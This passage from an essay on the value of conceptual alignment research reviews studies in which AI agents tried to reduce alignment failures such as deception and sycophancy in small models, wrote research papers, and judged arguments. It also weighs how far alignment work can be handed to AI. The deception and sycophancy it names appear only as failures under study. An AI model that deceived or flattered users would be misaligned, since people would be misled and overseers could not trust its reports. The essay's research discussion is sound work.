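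This calculation may underestimate what the early papers contributed, because the rate might have risen partly as a result of them. *Corrigibility* and *Risks from Learned Optimization* gave later researchers a vocabulary and a set of problems, and may have persuaded some of them to enter the field. Someone entering the field now can't expect to have the same effect unless they open up a question that today's researchers are missing.

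### AI agents as substitutes

AI agents may do research that would otherwise have needed another person. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking agents to reduce ten alignment failures in small models, including deception and sycophancy, which they define as deferring to a user's stated belief over the truth. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each method for about half an hour and received a score based on several benchmarks.

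The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. These ideas covered seven of the ten failures. In all seven cases, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods, while the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person, so a funder who wants a better score on an existing benchmark can buy many agent attempts for the price of one researcher.

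None of this was conceptual work, because people had already defined each failure and built tests for it. Chen and colleagues contrast their tasks with alignment problems that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting a model's latent knowledge, the subject of the 2021 report. They also point out that agents have nothing to optimise if a failure has no benchmark. Cheap agents could make some conceptual work more valuable, because once someone defines a new failure well enough to measure it, agents can quickly look for ways to reduce it.

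The agents also tended to have similar ideas. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an approach from the literature. They came up with more unusual methods when a second model rejected proposals that weren't novel enough. These did better than the usual methods in one behavioural audit and worse in another. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents that share training data and processes to produce more correlated research than people do. If one copy of a model misses an idea, the others probably will too, so a thousand copies shouldn't count as a thousand independent teams in the crowding model.

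Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more open-ended questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. These questions were also empirical, so the study doesn't show how well agents do conceptual research.

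It does suggest that, for these two questions, the judgement needed to turn first ideas into a good paper was harder to reproduce than the ideas themselves. The agents' first hypotheses were similar to the human authors' own, and the agents completed nearly all the engineering without help. But they abandoned their most ambitious hypotheses after weak tests on small datasets and never found a better approach. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues gave one of the questions to a second model, which had much the same problems, and they plan to test newer models.

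Models might also help measure how predictable a piece of research is. The blog post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes a test in which seven models each read papers with every claim except the main one hidden, then proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments per paper. Together, the models recovered all eight hidden claims from one paper but only two of seven from another. Five of the second paper's hidden claims concerned a single technique, so failing to think of that technique could explain most of the low score.

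All four papers in the test were empirical, and the models started with the main finding, so the test doesn't measure how easily someone else could have had the original idea. Researchers could run a similar test on conceptual work by giving a model only what was available before, for example, *Risks from Learned Optimization* and checking whether it proposes the same concept. The model's training data would have to end before 2019, because otherwise the model might remember the answer.

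Evidence about AI and conceptual work so far covers only parts of the job. The largest component of the index by Cooper and colleagues tests whether models rate arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI risk as human experts do. The other two test whether models' stated beliefs and preferences are consistent, and whether they can answer multiple-choice questions on decision theory. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, and the researchers estimated the highest achievable score at around 91. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024.

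Judging an argument is different from thinking of a new concept, and a single researcher supplied most of the ratings. Still, a model that judges arguments well could sort through thousands of candidates from another model, so progress on judging may lead to progress on producing them. Models are worse at choosing what to work on. On the pairs of empirical proposals that Baig and colleagues selected for their benchmark, the best model agreed with the experts' choices 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other experts.

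If AI systems learn to do conceptual research, they will limit how long today's contributions stay irreplaceable, much as an unlocking idea does. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* argues that people who dismiss other kinds of research because aligned AI could do it later should also lower their estimate of alignment research, since OpenAI and Anthropic plan to delegate alignment work to AI.

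This discount shouldn't apply equally to all conceptual research. Carlsmith argues that the difficulty of evaluating conceptual work could be a serious obstacle to automating it safely, although he expects automated empirical research to help. People must be able to tell whether an AI system's alignment research is sound before they rely on it, so they can't leave that problem entirely to the same system. Conceptual research on how to evaluate and supervise AI is therefore harder to replace with AI than research whose results nobody will need until after the handover.
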